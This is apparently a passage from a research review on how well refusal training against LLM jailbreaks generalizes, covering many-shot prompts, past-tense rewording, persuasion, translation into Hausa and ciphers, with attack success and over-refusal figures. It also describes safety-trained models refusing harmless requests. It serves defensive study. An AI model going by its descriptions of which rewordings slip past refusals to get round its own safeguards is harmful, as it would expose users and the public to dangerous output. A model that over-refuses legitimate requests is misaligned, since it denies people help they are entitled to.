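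The law held for models from several companies. On Claude 2.0, requests for deceptive content succeeded 1% of the time with 8 dialogues, 18% with 32 and 73% with 205. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so the attack needed fewer dialogues to work on them. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. If the attack relies on that ability, it may be difficult to lower α for harmful dialogues without making the model worse at learning from useful examples.

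### Training on ten dialogues and testing on thirty

Anil and colleagues first measured how ordinary safety training changed the law. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised its intercept, but neither lowered its exponent.

They then trained on the attack itself. For supervised training, they wrote prompts of one to ten dialogues in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless. The target answer was harmless in all eight combinations. They trained on about a billion tokens and tested with up to 30 dialogues. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts, again of up to ten dialogues. A second model scored the answers and penalized harmful ones.

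Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent almost unchanged and did not change K much. The supervised model had clearly learned what it was taught, because adding dialogues with harmless answers to the prompt no longer made its own harmless answers more likely. But adding dialogues with harmful answers still made harmful answers more likely, at about the same rate as before training.

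Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that after fine-tuning, the attack needed more dialogues but still eventually produced harmful outputs. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for why training might move the intercept more easily than the exponent. They treat the model as a Bayesian learner, which starts with prior odds on each kind of behaviour and updates them after every example. With only two kinds, safe and harmful, their account reduces to:

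odds of harmful behaviour after n dialogues = prior odds × R^n

R is how many times more probable each dialogue is under harmful behaviour than under safe behaviour. If the prior odds of harmful behaviour are one in a million and R is 2, about 20 dialogues make the odds even. If training cuts the prior odds by another factor of ten, it takes only three or four more dialogues to reach even odds, so a lasting fix would have to bring R close to 1.

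Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant. That training lowered the prior on harmful behaviour, but enough dialogues still overcame the lower prior. But on real models, their curve fitted about as well as the power law and two other curves, so a forecast far beyond the tested lengths, like the one for a million dialogues above, depends heavily on the choice of curve.

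### Changing the format, the topic or the attack

Anil and colleagues also tested variations of the attack on models that had not been trained against it. The results show what a defense would have to cover, but not whether protection from such training carries over.

Chat prompts contain role tags that mark who is speaking. A developer might try to detect the attack by its repeated tags, so the researchers swapped the user's and assistant's tags, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The exponent stayed about the same, but the intercept changed, apparently in the attacker's favour. The researchers suggest that safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats, which would be a case of mismatched generalization.

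The topic of the example dialogues mattered more. Prompts containing only dialogues about discrimination did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests for deceptive content. Dialogues drawn from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as dialogues about deception. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but the attack still became more effective as the prompt got longer. An attacker can therefore make up for missing examples of one harm with varied examples of others.

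Combining attacks is a more direct threat to a patch that only raises the intercept. When Anil and colleagues added an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. In the invented case, if a second attack lowers C from 6 back to 4, the attacker again needs 16 dialogues instead of 81. Adding a GCG suffix helped the attack a great deal when there were no dialogues but much less in long prompts, perhaps because the suffix worked only in the position it was optimized for.

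### A training run that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training from the earlier study, which Panickssery had also worked on. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from the prompt. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags, and the rest used random substitutes, because a company that runs a model can strip the real tags from what users type.

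The attacks in training came from two datasets, one showing an assistant answering harmful questions and the other showing it insulting the user. The researchers tested on new examples from both datasets and on two further sets of harmful requests not used in training. Two language models judged the answers to 100 prompts from each set. The table gives the average share they judged inappropriate when the prompt contained 48 dialogues (28 for the third set of harmful requests).

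| Test set | Used in training | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | Yes | 45% | 2% | 96% |
| Harmful requests 2 | No | 29% | 1% | 97% |
| Harmful requests 3 | No | 21.5% | 4% | 81% |
| Insults | Yes | 96.5% | 1.5% | 98% |

The protection clearly carried over to new collections of harmful requests. It also carried over to shorter prompts. The training prompts contained at least eight dialogues, but on prompts with four, insulting answers still fell from 42% to 2%.

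There is less evidence about changes of format. With substitute tags, the original model already gave proper answers to almost all the harmful requests, so training had little to improve. Only the insults are informative. One judge found 73% of the original model's answers inappropriate and the other 54%, and both figures fell to 2% or less after training. The substitute tags varied at random, but the model had seen many similar ones in training.

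Over-refusal doesn't explain the gains, because the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench than the original did. It also did just as well on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, so at least in this model, resisting harmful examples did not require losing the ability to learn from useful ones. The main drawback was in long ordinary conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one.

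The attack's slope disappeared on both new sets of harmful requests, but not on the first set, even though the training had included it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on that set would begin at around 256 dialogues, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this too long for the model, whose context window they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 128,000 tokens. If the estimate is right, an attacker could still jailbreak the fine-tuned model.

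### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is prompt length. Anil and colleagues tested on prompts three times as long as those they trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 dialogues for harmful requests and 65 for insults, then tested on at most 48. Their result shows that protection can hold at the lengths used in training, but it provides little evidence about longer prompts.

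This can't be the whole explanation. If the earlier training had worked on prompts with up to ten dialogues and failed on longer ones, the curve should have been flat at first and steeper afterwards. But Anil and colleagues describe a single exponent that hardly changed.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their substitute tags for the generalization, saying that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. This fits Yun and colleagues' finding that training on more varied attacks gives broader protection. The amount of data is unlikely to be the cause, since 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens total under 33 million tokens, compared with roughly a billion in the earlier supervised run.

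The models also differed. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, and that larger models needed more fine-tuning before they stopped picking up unwanted behaviour from the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model may therefore be easier to fix than the Claude models were.

Meta's earlier safety training may also have made the later fine-tuning of Llama easier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the family, describes fine-tuning on safe answers that follow unsafe examples, and reports that this neutralized even attacks with 256 dialogues. Meta's published safety results concentrate on its 405-billion-parameter model and use internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. If the 8B model had the same training, that training was not enough, because the model still gave harmful answers to 45% of the first set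 of requests.

The two teams also measured the slope differently. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, which assumes that K is 0. A higher K would also flatten that line, so their training may have raised K without changing the exponent. Either change would be a real fix, so the distinction hardly matters to a developer. Ackerman and Panickssery also averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, while Anil and colleagues summed it, but this mostly rescales C and K.

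A bigger problem is that both studies use the log-probability of a complete harmful answer, which is an imprecise measure of whether a model refuses. On the first set of harmful requests, fine-tuning raised Ackerman and Panickssery's measure by well under half at the longest prompts, yet inappropriate answers fell from 45% to 2%. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words, and averaging over the whole answer dilutes their effect. Anil and colleagues' earlier training might therefore have cut attack success substantially without changing the exponent. They report only log-probabilities for that training, so we can't calculate a relative reduction.

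Varied training examples can probably make a small model resist many-shot prompts at the lengths it was trained on. It is still unclear whether that resistance lasts at several times those lengths. Training one model on both datasets and testing it with hundreds of dialogues would do much to answer that question.

### Long prompts without harmful dialogues

In later work, Kim and colleagues conclude that training on harmful dialogues may not be an effective defence. They filled prompts for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with different kinds of material, then made one of 50 harmful requests. The length of the prompt mattered more than its content. On the Llama models, harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text often worked too.

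The study's results also don't follow a simple power law. Attack success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. In most of these experiments, though, the prompt began with an instruction to play a malicious role. With a safe instruction instead, the models generally resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. So the filler may mainly have helped a role-play attack. The study did not test whether many-shot training would have stopped that attack.

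Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, raised attack success on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models by adding long, harmless passages to harmful requests. The position of the request in the prompt made an important difference. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that padding with harmless text also weakened a defence based on written instructions to the model, until it did worse than having no instructions.

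Neither of the two training studies tested whether a model gives harmful answers when a harmful request follows harmless dialogues. Anil and colleagues included such prompts in their training but did not measure harmful answers to them. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only harmful or insulting dialogues as attacks.

### Other attack families

Neither study tested its many-shot-trained models against suffixes, persuasion, encoding or attacker-model search, so they provide no value of r(many-shot→B) for any other jailbreak family B. Protection against many-shot prompts with new topics or role tags is transfer within the many-shot family.

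There is some evidence that training against multi-turn attacks also protects against many-shot prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing methods, MTSA and MUSE, that train models on harmful multi-turn conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA cut many-shot success on HarmBench requests from 63.5% to 28%, a relative reduction of 56%, and MUSE cut it to 25%, a relative reduction of 61%. The success of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, fell by almost the same proportions, 55% with MTSA and 60% with MUSE.

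Equally strong protection against both attacks looks like a more general tendency to refuse. But some of it is over-refusal, since the Llama model refused 28% of harmless XSTest requests after MUSE training, up from 9%. The two attacks are also closely related, and Giarrusso and colleagues put them in the same family. The prompt length behind the many-shot figures is uncertain. Chen and colleagues label them as results for 32 dialogues in one place but give the same Llama figure for 64 in another.

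In the same tests, many-shot prompts succeeded only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Crescendo succeeded on 46% and 57% of HarmBench requests. A model that resists many-shot prompts can therefore still be vulnerable to a closely related attack. Chen and colleagues could only query these two models, so they couldn't tell whether many-shot training produced the resistance to many-shot prompts.

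## Refusal fine-tuning on rephrased, persuasive and encoded requests

Suffix and many-shot attacks add text around a harmful request without changing it. Rephrasing and encoding change the request itself, and persuasive prompts usually do too. To refuse, a model has to recognize the same intent in words that its safety training may never have included. These three kinds of attack are therefore a fairly direct test of whether refusal training has taught a model what to refuse or only what such requests usually look like.

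### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very small rewording, a change of tense. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, into questions about the past. For example, a request for help with cheating in an exam becomes a question about how students used to cheat in exams. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one answer harmful. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

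| Attack success rate (%) | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

A single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, so having 20 attempts explains only part of the effect. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, 20 attempts would succeed on practically all of them. They succeeded on 88%, so for a few requests nearly every rewording must have failed. On most models the attack did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes.

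The figures depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the success rate of past-tense requests fell to 65% on GPT-4o and 56% on R2D2. Future-tense requests succeeded more often on R2D2, at 65%.

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 against GCG suffixes, so its result is also evidence about transfer from suffixes to rephrasing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the undefended Zephyr, but the past-tense attack could not have succeeded on more than 100% of requests there. It still succeeded on 98% after suffix training, so the training reduced its success rate by at most 2% in relative terms. Under the stricter judge, the reduction could be as large as 44%.

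Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG suffixes that other researchers had optimized on Vicuna, an open model. As scored with the Llama judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Rephrasing requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. They take this to mean that developers patch the attacks they know about and leave newer models vulnerable to others. That may be right, but the suffixes could also have failed on GPT-4o because it has less in common with Vicuna than GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

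### The patch and what it cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They picked 50 of the 100 requests at random for training and kept the other 50 for testing. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of the training requests with a short refusal. They then trained four versions of the model, each on these refusals mixed with a different number of ordinary conversations. The numbers of conversations below are approximate, calculated from the proportions they report.

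| Share of refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Relative reduction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | – | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 68% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 97% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 100% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples stopped the attack completely on requests outside the training set, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests instead of 3%. The lightest mix looks like a better tradeoff. Llama 3 8B, the most resistant of the original models, had an attack success rate of 27% and refused 19% of the same harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on the lightest mix had a slightly lower attack success rate and refused far fewer harmless requests.

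The patch spread easily from one subject to another, as the refusals did in Yun and colleagues' grid of attackers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused all 100 test requests in the present tense, so it only had to extend those refusals to a new way of asking. It needed examples to do so, which is the study's best evidence that different ways of asking need separate patches.

After the patch, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested only direct and past-tense requests. We therefore know that r(past→past) is close to 100%, but not whether the patched model resisted persuasion, encodings, suffixes or the future tense. Testing the future tense would have taken little extra work, since they had already written the prompts. If future-tense success had stayed near 25%, the patch would have been very narrow, failing to transfer even to another change of tense.

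Their test of over-refusal also has a gap, because the harmless requests matched the harmful ones in subject but not in tense. A model that had learned to refuse questions about how people did things in the past would also refuse many ordinary history questions, and this test would miss most of those refusals.

Some later work aims to make a model's refusal independent of wording, instead of training against one rewording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes 100 harmful requests that a model refuses, pairs each with a jailbroken version, and trains the model to respond to the jailbroken version as it does to the original. However, the jailbroken versions in training come from PAIR, and the 100 test requests have the same format, so the test covers new requests but not new attacks.

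### The same patch on four open models

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the past-tense fine-tuning on four small open models, with refusals making up 5% or 30% of the training mix. It measured over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless requests from OR-Bench, which even the original models often refused.

| | Past-tense attack success (%): before / 5% mix / 30% mix | Harmless requests refused (%): before / 5% mix / 30% mix |
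|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 / 21 / 3 | 29 / 51 / 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 / 47 / 0 | 13 / 39 / 99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 / 0 / 0 | 71 / 89 / 95 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 / 21 / 8 | 44 / 58 / 92 |

The patch looks much worse on these models than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen stopped complying with past-tense requests only when it refused nearly everything that sounded risky. The 5% mix stopped the attack on Gemma, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72 to 43. The results are worse even though these models had an easier test, with training and test prompts that seem to come from the same 100 requests. The smaller amount of training data probably explains some of the difference. For Llama and Qwen, the whole mix was 1,000 examples, so 5% is about 50 refusals.

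Park and colleagues use their own method to try to repair only the part of the model that the attack exploits. They look for attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that matter when a past-tense request succeeds but not when it fails. They learn multipliers for the output of those heads that make the model refuse, fine-tune the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, and then remove the multipliers. On Llama, this cut the success rate of past-tense requests from 42% to 8%.

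Unlike Andriushchenko and Flammarion, they also tried two other attacks on a Llama model that they had apparently trained only on the past tense. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, a relative reduction of 93%. The success rate of LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as statements in formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%, a relative reduction of 50%. Taken at face value, these results mean that training on the past tense protected better against GCG's suffixes than against the past tense itself.

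Over-refusal is the more likely explanation for much of this drop. The same model refused 67% of the difficult harmless requests, up from 29%. A control experiment also supports this explanation. When Park and colleagues applied the whole procedure to attention heads that had nothing to do with tense, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell even further, to 5%, and the model refused 89% of the harmless requests.

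Their most surprising result on transfer comes from a baseline in which they fine-tuned Llama on GCG prompts, and separately on LogiBreak prompts, with 30% refusals in each mix. Each patch worked on its own attack, cutting GCG's success rate to 2% and LogiBreak's to 0%. But refusals of a set of plainly toxic prompts fell from 88.5% in the original model to 66% after the GCG patch and 59% after the LogiBreak patch. Refusals of the difficult harmless requests dropped to about 2% in both cases. So each patch made the model more willing to answer almost everything except the attack in its training set, and compliance with the toxic prompts roughly tripled. Kang and colleagues found similar negative transfer in image classifiers.

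The past-tense patch had the opposite effect, which may be due to how the training prompts look. Gibberish and formal logic rarely appear in normal conversation, so a model can learn to refuse them by their appearance, while the ordinary conversations in the training mix teach it to answer everything else. Past-tense requests look like normal questions, so learning to refuse them makes the model refuse other normal questions, both harmful and harmless. If this is right, patches for natural-sounding attacks protect against more of the other attacks than patches for strange-looking ones do, and they cause more over-refusal for the same reason. Park and colleagues ran these baselines on only one model, so this explanation is a guess based on three patches.

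### Questions that resemble a refused request

A developer can patch a single trick, such as a change of tense, once someone points it out. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested prompts that weren't written to trick the model. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, they used language models to write about 1,000 related, everyday-sounding questions, without instructing the models to get around safeguards. Many of the questions mention details that belong to a harmful answer. For comparison, they also generated about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request.

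At least one related question got a harmful answer from GPT-4 for 82% of the requests, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo for 93%. Plain paraphrases succeeded for 41% of the requests on GPT-4 and 66% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These rates are high largely because an attacker gets 1,000 tries. In a later test, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to an average of 36 out of 1,000 related questions and 22 out of 1,000 paraphrases, so any single question rarely got one. It's unclear how much of this is due to refusal training, because some of the questions may have had harmless answers.

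GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 29 of the 100 original requests in this test, and GPT-4o with none. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers of GPT-4o and the other resistant models had trained them on these requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 264 of 1,000 paraphrases and 123 of 1,000 related questions. GPT-4o's rate was 91% lower on the paraphrases but only 71% lower on the related questions. We would expect this pattern if training protects a model less as requests become less similar to the training examples. But these are two different models, not one model before and after training, so other differences between them could have produced it.

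Addepalli and colleagues also measured how similar each question was to the original request, using an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate fell as they required the questions to be more similar. This is weak evidence of fading, because the rate would almost certainly have fallen anyway. A stricter requirement leaves fewer questions to try, and a request counts as a success as soon as any one question works. The share of individual questions that succeed at each level of similarity would be a better measure.

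### Tense in newer models

Newer models should resist past-tense requests if developers patched that jailbreak after 2024. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three leading models from late 2025 on 60 requests about fraud, cheating, weapons and election interference in West Africa. Native speakers wrote versions in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, and each request appeared in several tenses. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with one attempt per prompt.

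| | English: present / past / future | Hausa: present / past / future |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38 / 83 / 37 | 70 / 85 / 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 / 92 / 58 | 67 / 83 / 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 / 85 / 43 | 52 / 78 / 23 |

Putting requests in the past tense raised the attacker's success rate in all six comparisons. Averaged over models and languages, past-tense requests succeeded 84.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the present tense and 42.8% for the future. Future-tense requests succeeded less often than direct ones, whereas in 2024 they had succeeded more often on every model. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that the past tense also works better than the future tense on image generators.

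Models may have improved since GPT-4o despite this result. They answered 60% of the requests when these were put in the plain present tense, so they had little tendency to refuse many of them in the first place. By contrast, JailbreakBench requests almost always failed when Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked them directly. An answer about how students cheated five years ago may also be useful to a teacher and of little use to a cheat, but a strict judge will still count it as a failure by the model. Human experts agreed with Said and Sani's judge, a Gemini model, on 87% of a sample.

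The table shows that the tense of a question still changed these models' answers well over a year after the attack became public. GPT-5.1 in English is the clearest case, with a rise from 38% to 83%. The developers may have trained against past-tense versions of the most dangerous requests without the protection spreading to milder ones, or they may not have trained against past-tense requests at all. Only a before-and-after test like the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo could distinguish these two explanations.

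### Defences built for persuasion

Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, compiled the list of forty persuasion techniques that many later studies use. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with each technique, and tried all forty in up to ten rounds, for up to 400 prompts per request. The attack succeeded on 92% of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4, and 94% to GPT-3.5. It never succeeded against two early Claude models in a shorter test of three rounds.

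Estimates of how often persuasion works vary widely. Mazeika and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.7% on the same Llama 2 model, probably in large part because they gave the attacker far fewer chances. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that scoring also affects the estimates, with Zeng and colleagues' attack succeeding in 79 of 150 cases under one procedure and 10 of 150 under another. A drop in persuasion's success rate is therefore meaningful only if the same team measured both rates in the same way.

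Zeng and colleagues tested three defences against persuasive prompts, and also against the PAIR and GCG attacks. The simplest was an instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. In the other two, a second model reduced each prompt to its core request before passing it to the target model. One used plain GPT-4 as the summarizer, and the other used GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, plus some harmless examples.

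| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Instruction | Plain summarizer | Summarizer trained on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, persuasion | 94 | 12 | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 42 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, GCG | 86 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4, persuasion | 92 | 38 | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-4, PAIR | 54 | 14 | 20 | 6 |

Zeng and colleagues were struck by how well defences against persuasion worked on the other attacks. They suggest that all jailbreaks may be a form of persuasion, even GCG's gibberish, because it pushes the model towards agreeing. If that were true, training a model to resist persuasion might protect it against every kind of jailbreak.

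A control in their table weakens this idea. The plain summarizer, which had no training on persuasion, cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 to 8%, the same as the trained one, so the persuasion training added nothing against suffixes. Summarizing works against them because a summary leaves out the gibberish. The training did help against persuasion, where the success rate was 42% with the plain summarizer and 4% with the trained one on GPT-3.5, and 46% and 2% on GPT-4. It also helped against PAIR on GPT-4, as PAIR's overlap with persuasion would suggest.

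The instruction had no such control, so an ordinary reminder to be safe might have worked as well as the remark about persuasion. GCG was also an easy test, because the team optimized the suffixes on open models and copied them to GPT-3.5, and any change to the surrounding text can make a copied suffix fail. The team also did not measure over-refusal. The instruction barely changed answer quality on MT-Bench, but that test did not detect R2D2's over-refusal either. With the summarizers, GPT-4's MT-Bench score dropped from 9.0 to about 6.6.

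### Fine-tuning on persuasive and hand-written prompts

None of these defences trains the target model to refuse. The closest to a direct test is still the persuasion-trained baseline in *MixAT*, whose results match those of the summarizer control. Learning to handle persuasion seems to help a lot against attacks that use persuasion but little against optimized gibberish.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) found a similar pattern on a much smaller problem, stopping a model from helping anyone build a bomb. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse a fixed set of jailbreaks. When they attacked the original model with PAIR, their classifier flagged 338 answers as harmful. It flagged one answer from the three fine-tuned versions combined, and that was a false alarm.

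The researchers were not surprised, since they considered PAIR's prompts close to the jailbreaks in the training set. The patch did worse against less similar attacks. Only one of the three versions resisted suffixes found by random search, and even that one produced a borderline answer. Another attack, which the researchers had devised for this subject, still worked on all three. Protection here seems to weaken as attacks become less like the jailbreaks in the training set, although the researchers judged which prompts were close only after seeing the results.

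This experiment also suggests that a model needs training against many kinds of attack even when the range of harmful requests is narrow. The model had only one subject to refuse, but some attacks still worked after it was fine-tuned on known jailbreaks.

### Why refusals may carry over between languages

Refusals appear to transfer between languages more easily than from the present tense to the past, even though translation seems to change a request far more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to two studies from 2024 in which preference training in English (rewarding a model for answers that people prefer) also changed its behaviour in other languages. In one, by Li, Yong and Bach, the training made models produce less toxic text in other languages. Producing less toxic text is not quite the same as refusing a harmful request, so this result is supporting evidence but doesn't measure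 r(English→other languages) for jailbreaks.

Their explanation is that a model that learned mostly from English text tends to convert other languages into much the same internal representations that it uses for English. If refusal training attaches refusals to the representation of a harmful request, and a request in French produces nearly the same representation, then the model will refuse the French request even if the training included no French examples. Later measurements of the activations behind refusal in several languages provide direct evidence about this explanation.

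By the same reasoning, a model has to represent the past and the present differently, or it could not distinguish a question about history from a request for help. Refusal training on present-tense requests can therefore teach the model to refuse based on a feature that past-tense questions lack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. It would explain why how much a request's wording changes is a poor guide to whether the protection will still work.

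The hypothesis also predicts that refusals will be less reliable in languages a model handles poorly, because the model may be able to answer a request without forming the same representation of it as in English. Said and Sani cite a 2023 result by Yong and colleagues in which translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. In Said and Sani's own test two years later, switching present-tense requests from English to Hausa raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.1 from 38% to 70%, but slightly lowered it on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

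Said and Sani suspect that developers trained the newer models on translation attacks published in earlier papers, but better knowledge of Hausa could have had the same effect. They also suggest that Claude refuses more in Hausa because it is less sure what the user means. If so, its apparent safety is partly over-refusal. Their test set included no harmless requests in Hausa, which would have tested this.

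### Ciphers and what a model can read

Encoded requests add a step that translated ones mostly don't, since the model has to decode the text before it can do anything with it. We can write the attack success rate as a product:

attack success rate = d × c

An encoded attack's success rate is d × c, where d is the share of requests that the model decodes correctly and c is the share of decoded requests that it answers harmfully. If a model decodes 40% of requests and complies with half of those, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Training that cuts the rate to 10% may have halved c, which is what the developer wants, or halved d, which means only that the model has become worse at decoding requests.

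For a weak model, d can be close to zero. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the tested models could decode ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. The researchers excluded those cases from their results, as any study of transfer should. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, could read some Base64 and gave at least partly harmful answers to 21% and 18% of the encoded requests. Their greater ability made them easier to attack, as Wei and colleagues also found when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

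Refusals may fail to carry over to ciphers because the model doesn't understand the request until it has started answering. A model fluent in French probably represents the meaning of a French request by the time it has finished reading it, so it can refuse from the first word of its answer. With a cipher, the model may have to work through the letters one by one, and sometimes it does this in the answer itself, so it has already started to comply by the time it has decoded the harmful request. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and how much decoding a model does before it answers probably varies with the cipher.

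Some evidence suggests that models can decode harmful text nearly as well as harmless text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) compares the two in four easy ciphers. GPT-4o's rate of exact decoding was only 6 percentage points lower for harmful instructions than for harmless text. A model that reliably recognized the harm while reading would probably have shown a larger gap, though decoding a request is different from fulfilling it.

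As models become more capable, they could eventually become less vulnerable to ciphers. If a model learned to read Base64 as fluently as French, its refusals might carry over to Base64 as they seem to between languages. Vulnerability to a cipher would then rise while the model is learning to read it and fall once the model reads it easily. Recent results are compatible with that fall. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed methods of disguising a request succeeded in only 0.17% of about 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, while single persuasive prompts succeeded in 3.00% and 0.42%. But Anthropic may well have trained these models on these disguises, since most of them have been public for years.

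An attacker can also switch to harder ciphers. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that leading models can learn an unfamiliar cipher from the prompt alone, and that their safety training has much less effect when they use it. As models improve, they become able to use new ciphers that no refusal training has covered. A developer who trains on known encodings is therefore relying on the protection to extend to others.

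A fairly simple experiment could measure whether refusal does spread to new ciphers. A researcher would fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests in, say, Base64 and Morse code, then test it on ciphers left out of the training. No study of this kind seems to have appeared for refusals in the model itself, although some reasoning models have resisted encoded requests after safety training that included none. The experiment would need to report both d and the attack success rate, before and after training. It would also need to include harmless requests in the held-out ciphers, because the easiest thing for a model to learn from such training is to refuse anything it has to decode.

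The training data would be easy to produce. When Wei and colleagues asked Claude v1.3 to disguise a prompt, it sometimes used Base64 without any hint, and GPT-4 produced a mixture of Spanish and altered spelling. Wei and colleagues point out that developers could use this ability to find codes a model understands and train on them automatically, before an attacker finds them. Training on a variety of codes may help protection generalize, since Ackerman and Panickssery's random role tags seem to have done this for protection against many-shot prompts.

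Another approach is to change how a model produces harmful answers, so that the wording of the request matters less. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that removing weights that the Qwen models rely on for harmful answers reduced the share of Base64 requests that got at least partly harmful answers from 21% to 2% on the 14B model and from 18% to 3% on the 32B model.

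## Training against disturbed activations instead of particular prompts

A harmful request can be phrased as a question about the past, translated into Hausa or written as code, and no training set can include every version. But a model processes every version the same way. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes the embeddings through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. Perhaps every successful jailbreak has to produce a similar pattern of activations before the model will write a harmful answer. If so, developers could train against that pattern directly and protect the model from types of attack that nobody has listed yet.

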